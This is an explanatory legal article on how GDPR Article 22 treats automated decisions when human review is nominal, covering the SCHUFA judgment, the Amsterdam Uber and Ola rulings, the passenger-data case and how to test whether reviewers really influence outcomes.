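# How data protection law protects people when human oversight of automated decisions is weak

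## What do data protection rules say about decisions made by machines?

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and pass on information about people. In the European Union, its main instrument is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Most of the GDPR covers the handling of data, but Article 22 restricts the use of computer systems to decide, on their own, matters as serious as a loan or a job. Banks, employers, online platforms and public bodies use such systems, and many assign a member of staff to check the output. How much protection people get depends heavily on what that member of staff actually does.

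In an invented example, Marta applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank sends her details to a credit-scoring company, which returns a numerical estimate of how likely she is to repay. The bank's software compares this number with a threshold and marks the application for refusal. Jonas, who works in the lending department, opens the file, sees the mark and clicks "confirm". Marta gets the refusal by email that evening.

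The GDPR (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) has names for most of these people. Marta is the data subject, the identifiable person whose personal data the others are processing. Personal data means any information relating to such a person, so it covers the salary and address Marta typed in as well as the score somebody else calculated about her. The controller is whoever determines why and how the data is processed, which for the lending decision is the bank. The scoring company is also a controller if it decides for itself what to collect and how to score. If it only ran calculations on the bank's instructions, it would be a "processor". Working out the score is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, health, reliability or performance at work.

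The GDPR does not define a separate role for Jonas. Under Article 29, he may handle Marta's data only on the bank's instructions, unless a law requires otherwise. This makes him part of the controller and hardly an independent check on it. Marta's partner, who was also counting on the loan, is an affected person. But if the bank processed no data about him, he is not a data subject, and the GDPR gives him no rights over the decision.

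### Where the rule comes from

Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the rule to France in the 1970s, where a news report revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link the state's records on every citizen through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law. The government's draft of August 1976 barred courts and public administrations from basing an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and made it stricter for courts.

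The French Act of 1978 was stricter for courts than for administrative and private bodies, and the difference was the word *seul* ("sole"). An administrative or private decision could not have an automated profile as its *seul fondement*, or sole basis, while a court decision could not have one as its *fondement*. A French bank could therefore use a computer profile as long as something else also went into the decision, but a judge could not rely on one even in part. The European rules that followed adopted the weaker "sole basis" restriction.

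The French legislators were mostly worried about the future. According to Djeffal, their report looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned that decisions might lose their "humane character", though it conceded that human decisions are also fallible. It also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

The European Commission took up the French idea in its 1990 proposal for a Data Protection Directive. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, describes two fears that the Commission recorded. The first was that if powerful institutions decide on the basis of someone's "data shadow" alone, that person loses the ability to influence the outcome. The second, recorded in 1992, was that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result, because it has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility.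 This second fear describes Jonas closely. Oddly, the drafters responded to this fear about human decision-makers with a rule about decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

Article 15 of the Directive, adopted in 1995, required each member state to grant people a right not to be subject to such decisions. Bygrave pointed out that a state could comply by leaving each individual to exercise the right, so automated decisions went ahead unless someone objected. Even a successful objection achieved little on Bygrave's reading, because the controller had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, describe Article 15 as "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented".

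When the EU was replacing the Directive, the European Parliament tried to close the gap. Under its 2014 text, profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and had to include a human assessment and an explanation. Djeffal considers this stricter than the French law had been. The legislators dropped "predominantly" during negotiations between Parliament, the Commission and the member states. As a result, the final text, read literally, does not cover largely automated decisions that involve a person, which Parliament's wording would have covered.

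### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Paragraph 1 gives the data subject a "right not to be subject" to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling counts as automated processing here. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the provision in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), paragraph 1 applies only if three conditions are all met.

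1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU reads it broadly, broadly enough that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. In practice this means that no person had a meaningful part in it.
3. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant ones. Legal effects, in Bygrave's account of the same phrase in the Directive, are those that alter or determine a person's rights or duties. For the rest, recital 71 (recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, along with online recruitment without any human intervention.

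Marta's refusal clearly meets the first and third conditions. Everything turns on Jonas.

Djeffal reports that commentators disagree on whether only unfavourable decisions count as significant. Some also argue that Article 22 should be read as requiring the processing to evaluate aspects of the person, as Article 15 did, while others point out that the GDPR dropped this condition. The condition would limit Article 22 to profiling, whereas without it the article would cover automated decisions about individuals generally.

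Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction in three cases. The first is a decision necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject. This is stricter than the Directive, which required only that the decision be taken in the course of a contract, provided that the person got what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards. A bank that could just as well have let Jonas decide may struggle to show that the automated decision was necessary. The second case is a decision authorised by EU or national law, if that law contains suitable safeguards; recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.

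The third is explicit consent, which the Commission had ruled out as an exception during work on the 1995 Directive. Marta's consent would be open to challenge if the bank made the loan conditional on it and the processing was not necessary for the contract. Under Article 7, such a condition counts against consent being freely given. Apart from these three exceptions, Article 23 lets legislators restrict the rights in Article 22 for aims such as public security, taxation or social security, provided the restrictions are necessary and proportionate.

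Paragraph 3 requires controllers that rely on the contract or consent exception to put suitable safeguards in place, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 sets no such minimum for decisions authorised by law, and Lazcoz and de Hert complained in 2022 that the GDPR did not specify which safeguards would be suitable. The CJEU has since held, drawing on recital 71, that the authorising law must provide at least the same three rights and must also oblige the controller to use sound statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination. Paragraph 3 is designed so that a person reviews the software's decision only after it has taken effect, and only if the data subject asks.

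Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories: data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use these data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and an ordinary contract is not enough. Both grounds also require suitable safeguards. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, public guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives the same two grounds.

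### A prohibition or a right?

Lawyers argued for years about what kind of "right" paragraph 1 of Article 22 contains. Some read it as a right that Marta has to invoke, so the bank may let its software decide until she objects. Others read it as a prohibition, so the bank may not do so unless an exception applies, even if Marta never objects. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, counts Brkan, Mendoza and Bygrave among the defenders of a prohibition, together with the Article 29 Working Party, the body through which Europe's data protection authorities issued joint guidance before the GDPR took effect. Tosoni, and Thouvenin and colleagues, argued for a right that the data subject must invoke.

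The wording of Article 22 supported those who read it as a right to invoke. Its placement also supported them to some extent, since it shares a section of the regulation with the right to object. But if Marta's silence were enough to let the bank proceed, as their reading implies, it is hard to see why the bank would ever need her *explicit* consent under paragraph 2.

Djeffal adds the practical argument that controllers would be tempted to break a rule that takes effect only when individuals invoke it, in the hope that few will. Mike adds that the burden of finding out about a decision and then objecting would fall on the people least able to bear it.

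The CJEU held in SCHUFA that Article 22(1) of the GDPR lays down "a prohibition in principle", and that nobody has to invoke its infringement individually. A bank that lets software decide alone therefore needs an exception from the start, even if Marta never complains.

### What a person's involvement takes away

The prohibition's second condition, that the decision be solely automated, creates a structural weakness in the law. If Jonas's involvement counts as meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and paragraph 1 does not apply. The bank then needs none of the three exceptions. Marta has no right under paragraph 3 to have a person review her case or to contest the outcome, and the special limit on sensitive data in paragraph 4 no longer applies, leaving only the ordinary rules on such data. She may also lose the extra information that the GDPR requires for solely automated decisions.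 Article 22 has no intermediate level of protection for a decision that was mostly automated.

This is defensible when the human involvement is real. Marta has then had her human assessment before the refusal and does not need a right to request one afterwards (though Jonas may still have judged badly, and she still cannot contest the result under paragraph 3). But the bank gains just as much from a nominal review, one that exists on paper and has no influence on the outcome, if nobody checks whether it was real. Having an employee click to confirm a decision also takes much less effort than relying on an exception with safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert report Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's criticism that organisations often include nominal human involvement to keep a decision outside Article 22.

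Nominal human involvement should not exempt a decision from the prohibition on "solely" automated decisions. Bygrave argued in 2000 that "solely" has to be a relative term, because people write the software and so no decision is entirely free of human influence. The term should therefore also cover a decision that bears someone's name but that no one actively assessed. Under the Working Party's guidelines, too, a controller cannot escape the prohibition by fabricating human involvement. It is harder to say exactly what counts as a real review.

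The prohibition applies even if Marta does not invoke it, but someone still has to establish the facts that trigger it, and the bank holds those facts. Marta sees an email from the bank and cannot tell whether Jonas studied her file for twenty minutes or two seconds. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that data subjects cannot see the person in the loop, because no individual right entitles them to learn about that person's part in the decision.

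### Duties that apply either way

Whatever Jonas did, the bank is processing personal data, and the rest of the GDPR applies. Recital 72 makes this explicit for profiling. The CJEU held in SCHUFA that any processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 and have a legal basis under Article 6, even where a national law authorises a solely automated decision. For Marta's loan the main duties are these:

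- The bank needs a legal basis for using her data at all. Article 6 lists six, among them consent, necessity for a contract and the controller's legitimate interests, which public authorities cannot rely on in performing their tasks.
- It must process the data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and use only what is relevant and necessary for the purpose. Sensitive data need a further justification under Article 9.
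- The data must be accurate. If the score reflects a debt that Marta has paid off, the bank and the scoring company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase the entry without delay. While they check, Article 18 lets her have the use of the disputed data restricted.
- Where the legal basis is legitimate interests or a public task, she may object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her situation. The controller must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims.
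- The controller must build safeguards into the system when it chooses the means of processing (Article 25). For decisions about individuals that follow a systematic and extensive evaluation based on profiling, recital 91 calls for a data protection impact assessment, a documented study of the risks made beforehand. It does not ask whether the decisions are *solely* automated.

These duties apply even when a person is involved in the decision, a case Article 22 does not cover. However, they protect Marta less directly. She can use them to challenge the data and the way the bank handled them, and a refusal based on a false entry may well be overturned as a result, but none of them expressly entitles her to a fresh decision by a human.

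Accountability is the duty that bears most directly on Jonas. Under Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with the principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 extends this duty of proof to the whole regulation. A bank that relies on his review to stay outside Article 22 should therefore be able to produce evidence that the review was real. Lazcoz and de Hert would build on this duty by treating human intervention less as an individual right and more as something the controller has to plan in its impact assessment, keep evaluating while the system is in use, and prove.

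## When does a person's involvement count as real?

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the GDPR contains no test for how much human involvement takes a decision outside it. Under a literal reading, Jonas's click on "confirm" might be enough. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading before the GDPR took effect, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so in 2023. It is still difficult to distinguish a reviewer who checks the decision from one who only clicks "confirm", because both can leave the same trace in the bank's records.

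### The 2018 guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party addressed this question in its guidelines on automated decisions and profiling (WP251). It last revised them in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, still relies on them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), reproduces the guidelines' passages on human involvement.

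If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the Working Party considers the human involvement fabricated and the decisions still solely automated. To count, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its impact assessment how far people take part in the decisions and at what stage. In the Working Party's example of a decision that falls outside Article 22, a system in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

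These passages cover both what the reviewer is able to do and what the reviewer's work changes, and one can be present without the other. Suppose Jonas has ten years' experience in lending and may overturn any refusal, but confirms every one without opening the file. He has authority and competence, but his confirmations don't influence the result, so Article 22 applies.

The question is harder if Jonas reads every file for twenty minutes and still agrees with the software each time. The outcomes are again the same as the software would have produced alone, but it would be odd to call his review nominal for that reason, because then only disagreement could count as review. A more sensible reading, and probably what the Working Party meant, is that a reviewer has influence if they would change the outcome when the file gave them a reason to. This is also much harder to prove, because it depends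 on what Jonas would have done in cases that may never have reached him.

### What the Dutch and Spanish authorities look for

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone furthest in spelling out what a reviewer needs. Its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025) contains dozens of questions for organisations, grouped under people, technology, process and governance. The authority warns that the document is not a checklist and that whether intervention is meaningful depends on the circumstances of each case. The final version came out in July 2025 and kept the four groups, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The Spanish page is shorter and covers many of the same points, but there "competence" means the legal power to change the outcome, which the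 Working Party called "authority".

Taken together, the guidelines and the two authorities' criteria come down to six conditions:

- The reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, in practice as well as on paper. In a Spanish example, a prison officer handles a report with an algorithm's prediction of whether an inmate will reoffend. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision on parole, so the officer's involvement does not count. The Dutch authority describes a manager who sees at once that the software has linked a poor-performance alert to the wrong employee, but whom nobody has taught to correct the system.
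- Competence covers the subject matter and the system. A health professional who checks an automated diagnosis should know the relevant specialty. Reviewers should also understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results and how often it is wrong. If no single person has both kinds of knowledge, the Dutch authority suggests a team.
- The reviewer needs information, which may have to go beyond what the system used. An algorithm might read an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud where a person would spot a misplaced comma. If reviewers have no room to consider anything further, the decision may still count as solely automated in the Dutch authority's view.
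- There must be enough time. The AEPD calculates that someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each day would have to read 21 pages a minute. The Dutch authority sets no minimum, because the time needed depends on the decision.
- Independence means that nobody penalises reviewers for disagreeing or pushes them towards a result. An employer that has invested heavily in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or may limit how many of its outputs they can dispute. In Polish job centres, the Dutch authority reports, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, and they rarely departed from its results for fear of punishment.
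- The reviewer must have actual influence on outcomes. Permission to overrule the system is not enough if the reviewer does not use it when a case calls for it.

A bank can document most of these before Jonas sees a file. It can write down his powers, train him, give him access to the applicant's documents and cap his caseload. Influence shows only in what he then does, so a bank that meets the other five conditions may still employ someone who confirms every result. It is hard to imagine a reviewer having influence without those conditions, because someone with three seconds per file, or no power to change the result, cannot usefully influence it, however conscientious they are.

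Neither authority sets numerical thresholds for these conditions. That is defensible because a parking permit and a parole application need different amounts of attention, but it leaves a bank unsure whether six minutes per refusal is enough and gives a determined controller plenty of room to argue. The Dutch authority also acknowledges that reviewers have their own biases and that asking people for more information can be intrusive. A decision may therefore still be unfair even when the review meets the conditions to count as real.

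The authority had already addressed the timing of the review, which mattered a great deal for Uber, in an opinion for the Dutch tax ministry. That opinion, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), places the reviewer between the automated outcome and its consequences for the person. A check that comes after the consequences have begun is too late to take the decision outside Article 22, though it may still serve as a safeguard under paragraph 3.

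### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the drivers had asked how the companies' algorithms worked. The court held that the GDPR entitled them to this explanation only for solely automated decisions within Article 22, so their claim to it depended largely on whether a person had been involved in the decisions.

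Uber used one system to match passengers with drivers and another to set the fare in advance. A third Uber system, called ERAF, applied dozens of rules to look for fraud. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for its drivers and kept profiles of their earnings.

Human involvement mattered most in the case of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged possible fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that two members of its operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. The team worked in Kraków and, according to Uber, investigated every case manually.

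A lower court had accepted much the same account two years earlier. WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that Uber's deactivations followed a unanimous decision by two employees, and Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, reports that the court found meaningful human intervention in the fraud checks. In Ola's case, by contrast, the lower court found that an algorithm had made deductions from one driver's earnings.

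Uber's arrangement looked good on paper because it had two reviewers, who apparently had the power to decide and instructions to look beyond the software's output. But the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the reviewers had done in these cases, and BDK Advokati report that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions on three of the four drivers. The court also found no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers or let them give their side.

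According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and had then decided on the basis of that conversation whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". It found that the three deactivations were solely automated and that Uber had infringed Article 22.

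The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview may not deserve so much weight. It suggests that someone spent time on the case and heard information the software did not have, which covers two of the six conditions. It does not show that the interviewer could have kept the driver on the platform, or would have done so after a good answer. A reviewer can also do a proper job from documents alone. The interview is best understood as evidence that happened to be available in a case where Uber had offered little else. A company would be taking a risk if it relied on the ruling by having staff phone each driver before confirming the software's decision. The court did not have to decide what happens when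 a driver says that the interview was a formality.

The decisions about work and pay raised less argument about human reviewers, since hardly anyone could check a fare that software calculates separately for every ride. The court had to decide whether the effects were serious enough for Article 22, and it found that they were. According to TaxiPoint, a trade publication, the court reasoned that Uber's variable fare system makes one decision after another, and that together these decisions determine how much a driver earns. Ola had to provide information about its earnings profiles and fraud scores on the same basis.

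In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to carry out the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The 2026 fine

A separate complaint, brought by the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in France, led to a much larger penalty. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000, partly for giving drivers too little information about the automated decisions. The main finding, according to the French authority CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), was that Uber had suspended accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", temporarily on suspicion of fraud and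 temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings.

Uber disputes part of this. In a Reuters report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently closed those accounts without human review. It also denied automating any permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* recorded in October 2026 that no court had made a final decision.

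The two sides disagree about the facts on ratings, but on fraud both could be right about what happened. Uber's reviewers may have looked at every account before it closed for good, while the software had already blocked the driver some days earlier. The authority treated the earlier block as a separate decision because it stopped the driver's income through Uber. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. If the courts uphold this, a careful final review will not excuse an earlier harmful step that nobody reviewed. A company would also have to have a person review the suspension before it takes effect, or fit the suspension into one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The second route seems more realistic for fraud that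 is still going on.

Pay and ride allocation are also back in court. In a collective claim from 2026, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber sets drivers' pay and assigns rides without human intervention, and that no exception in Article 22 covers this.

### A human check on every match

In the Uber cases, a court and a regulator looked back at whether a review had taken place. The CJEU's judgment of 21 June 2022 on airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), concerned a law that already required a human check, and the Court set out what that check had to involve.

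The case began when a Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking details to a passenger information unit in each country. The unit's software compares the details with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must then review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

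The Court had figures from 2018 and 2019, when individual review found that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of every six passengers it identified. Without that review, the police would have received the names of all the passengers the software flagged. The Court accepted the scheme only on a strict reading of the directive, and human review was an important part of that reading.

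The Court set fairly specific requirements for this review. States must give the units enough staff and resources. The units must have clear and precise rules for their staff, so that they treat people in the same position alike and do not discriminate. They also need objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes. Staff must be able to check that the automated processing does not discriminate, and they must document their reviews so that others can verify that the work was lawful. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities that receive the result must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

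Much of this overlaps with the six conditions, but the emphasis on written criteria is new. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to have room for judgment that no algorithm can reproduce. The CJEU was more worried about reviewers applying different standards, which is understandable when the result may be a police investigation. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict. The more closely a bank's rules determine Jonas's answer, the more his review resembles another step of the program, but with no rules at all, Marta's loan depends on who reviews her file.

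The Court also held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out machine learning that can change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that if a system is opaque, it may be impossible to find out why the program flagged a particular passenger. The reviewer would then have nothing to check the match against, and the passenger would struggle to challenge the result in court.

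This does not ban machine learning as such. A developer can train a model and then freeze it, which may avoid the objection about criteria that change by themselves. But if staff still cannot tell why the model flagged someone, what the Court said about opacity also applies.

The ruling interprets the passenger data directive in light of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it does not directly govern a bank, and Marta's lawyer could use it only by analogy. The analogy is good on at least one point, because a reviewer who cannot find out what a credit score is based on is in much the same position as an officer who cannot find out why the program picked a passenger.

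### Who has to prove that the review was real?

The bank holds the evidence about Jonas's review, so if Marta had to prove that the review was not real, nominal review would be a nearly perfect defence. Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, which supports putting the burden on the bank instead. The Amsterdam court in effect took the same approach. Because Uber had relied on the Kraków team, the court expected Uber to explain what the team had done, rather than asking the three drivers to show that it had been idle. Uber's failure to explain counted against it.

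The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes a similar view of public bodies. In its 2024 opinion, it says that the official who reviews a selected case must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The controller must be able to account for this if necessary, so that the person selected can defend themselves in court.

Some controllers would find that difficult even if they had nothing to hide. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the country's tax office about the automated tools it uses to select tax returns and benefit applications for closer checks. It described the answers in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the responsible minister. The tax office was using more than 100 such tools. For over half of them, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented basis. In some cases there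 was no human intervention, and in others the tax office did not know whether there was any.

The authority added that the law does not always require a person to be involved at this stage, since being selected for an ordinary check may have no serious consequences. In its published response, the tax office (Belastingdienst) repeated the concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office could not yet show that it did.

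For the people selected, the difference between those two possibilities matters less than it might seem. A diligent official may have looked at every file, but a controller that does not know whether this happened cannot demonstrate it. If the burden of proof is on the controller, a court should treat the doubt as a reason to apply Article 22. The weakness of this approach is that someone first has to ask whether the files were reviewed. The drivers in Amsterdam had a union's support and the tax office was answering a regulator, while Marta has only an email.

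### What an override rate can show

One piece of evidence is the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate, and a bank whose staff have confirmed all 40,000 refusals seems to have a problem. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an outcome, but only as "a starting point for further investigation".

The bank could reasonably reply that a low overturn rate may mean the software is accurate. If one in a hundred of the software's refusals is wrong, a perfect reviewer will overturn 1% of them. If the bank improves the software so that only one in a thousand is wrong, the perfect reviewer's rate falls to 0.1%. A regulator that treated low rates as proof of nominal review would penalise the bank for using the better system. It would also give Jonas a reason to overturn a few sound decisions every week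 to keep his rate up. This seems a decisive objection to any fixed minimum rate.

A low override rate is not necessarily reassuring. The bank attributes the rate to the accuracy of its software, but the rate is no evidence of that accuracy. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 refusals are wrong. A careful reviewer who finds nearly all of them has an override rate of about 2%. A careless reviewer who overturns 200 refusals at random has the same rate but corrects only four of the errors on average. A third reviewer overturns nothing and leaves all 200 errors in place. Nobody could distinguish the first reviewer from the second by the rate alone, and the third could claim that there were no errors to find.

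If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and its errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 files contain no errors is about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to reach even 1 in 20, the error rate would have to be about 0.3% or lower. So a bank that defends its reviewers' record of confirming 1,000 decisions in a row should have separate evidence that its software is at least that accurate.

For loan refusals such evidence is scarce, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Predicting accurately is also only part of a reviewer's job. Marta's score may be a fair estimate based on her data but leave out the permanent contract she signed last week.

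A high overturn rate is not conclusive either. In the CJEU's figures, reviewers cleared at least five in six of the passengers the software had flagged. That is good evidence that the review influenced the outcome, and equally good evidence that the software performed poorly. In another setting, a high rate could come from staff who distrust the system for no good reason, or who overturn refusals for applicants they like.

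The Dutch authority's other suggestions come closer to testing what Jonas would do if a file gave him a reason to disagree. The controller can plant misleading data or false outputs in the reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer notices them. It can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer and compare the two. It can also mix in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that the reviewer cannot assume that it selected every file. If Jonas catches 45 of 50 planted errors, an override rate of 1% on real applications would suggest that the system is good, but if he catches only three, the bank can no longer explain the low rate that way.

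These tests cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and the authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The tests also cost money, and a bank that suspects it would fail them has little incentive to run them unless a regulator or court treats their absence as a gap in its evidence. The Amsterdam court asked for much less. A few examples of a conversation with a driver determining the outcome would have given it evidence to weigh, but Uber had not produced any.

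## What if the outcome is settled before anyone looks at the case?

Even a reviewer who meets all six conditions cannot help people whose files she never sees. In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 applications for its graduate scheme. Software rejects 7,000 of them because an answer on the form fails a requirement, such as having a degree in a particular subject. It ranks the other 3,000, and a recruiter named Priya reads the top 500 and decides whom to interview.

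Suppose 8% of the 7,000 applicants the filter rejected, or 560 people, met the company's own criteria for the next stage. Priya can't help any of them, even if she has all the time she needs, full authority over her 500 files and perfect judgment. She also can't help anyone the software mistakenly ranked 501st or lower. In total, the company rejects 9,500 of the 10,000 applicants without a person reading anything they wrote.

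Tests of Priya's work would not reveal this, because her override rate and her success at spotting planted errors both measure what she does with the 500. The company can also truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired. In airline passenger screening, the human check reaches the people whom a false match would harm, whereas hiring software passes on only the people it favours.

Priya would do more good by instead reading 500 of the filter's rejections chosen at random. She could expect to find about 40 of the 560 wrong rejections, which would help few of those applicants but test the filter very well. Even 200 random files would contain about 16 wrong rejections on average, and almost certainly at least one. The company would learn that its filter was faulty, and could fix it and rerun all 7,000 applications.

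Whether Article 22 gives the company any reason to do this depends on what counts as the decision. The company can argue that the hiring process as a whole is the decision, and that it is not solely automated because Priya is part of it. But if each applicant's outcome is a separate decision, her involvement has no bearing on 9,500 of them.

### Where is the decision?

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) study what they call multi-stage profiling, in which automated and human steps together produce an outcome. They identify five complications for Article 22, and Priya's company faces all of them.

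A process can have adequate human input in general but none for a particular subset of people. The wording of Article 22 covers this fairly well, because it protects "the data subject", who is an individual. Someone whom the filter rejected was subject to a decision in which nobody took part, whatever Priya did with other people's files. Recital 71's example of online recruitment without human intervention fits this person exactly. The company therefore needs one of the exceptions for its filter. A bank that sends only borderline applications to Jonas likewise needs an exception for the rest.

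It is harder to say where the decision is for the other 3,000. It could be the calculation of the ranking score, the cut-off at 500 or Priya's own choice. A score has no effect on anyone until there is a cut-off, and a manager may have set the cut-off after working out how many files Priya could read. It would be hard to call this human involvement in the case of the applicant ranked 2,000th, because the manager knew nothing about any applicant. The applicant ranked 40th, whom Priya read and turned down, has a human decision to complain about, but Priya may have been able to see the ranking as she read.

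Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect has to occur before it counts as significant. The ranking score could have ruined anyone's chances, but it actually helped 500 people and shut out 2,500. If potential effects are enough, Article 22 might cover almost any score that somebody could use against a person. If only actual effects count, the company cannot tell whether the prohibition applies when it calculates a score.

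The remaining two complications are closely related. Automated steps early in a process can rule out outcomes even when a human decides later. Priya, for example, can pick anyone on her list, but the list omits the 560. A legal test that focuses on the last step may also draw attention away from the earlier ones. In a 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt called this last point perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the options of whoever decides at the end. Hildebrandt's example is software that estimates how much someone is willing to pay. An insurer or landlord may use the estimate in a decision that a staff member formally makes, and so keep it outside Article 22.

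Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. Hildebrandt pointed out that a case on this gap was already pending before the CJEU.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics, assumes that the person will behave as the group has behaved, and sells the resulting probability to lenders and other businesses. In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

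OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the CJEU whether the automated calculation of a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender then "draws strongly" on the score.

The Wiesbaden court worried about what would happen if SCHUFA's score did not count as an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the additional information that the GDPR requires about such decisions. The lender might have to, but could not, because lenders generally do not know how the agency arrived at the score. OQ could therefore have been unable to get the information from either company. Article 22 would not have applied to the score either. The CJEU agreed that treating the score as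 a mere "preparatory act" would create a risk of circumvention and "a lacuna in legal protection".

The Court therefore applied the three conditions of Article 22 to the score, where one might have expected it to apply them to the refusal:

- On whether there was a decision, its broad reading of the word was enough.
- On whether the decision was solely automated, it observed that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and that the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated. It needed only a paragraph for this.
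- On whether the effects were significant, it turned to the lenders. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

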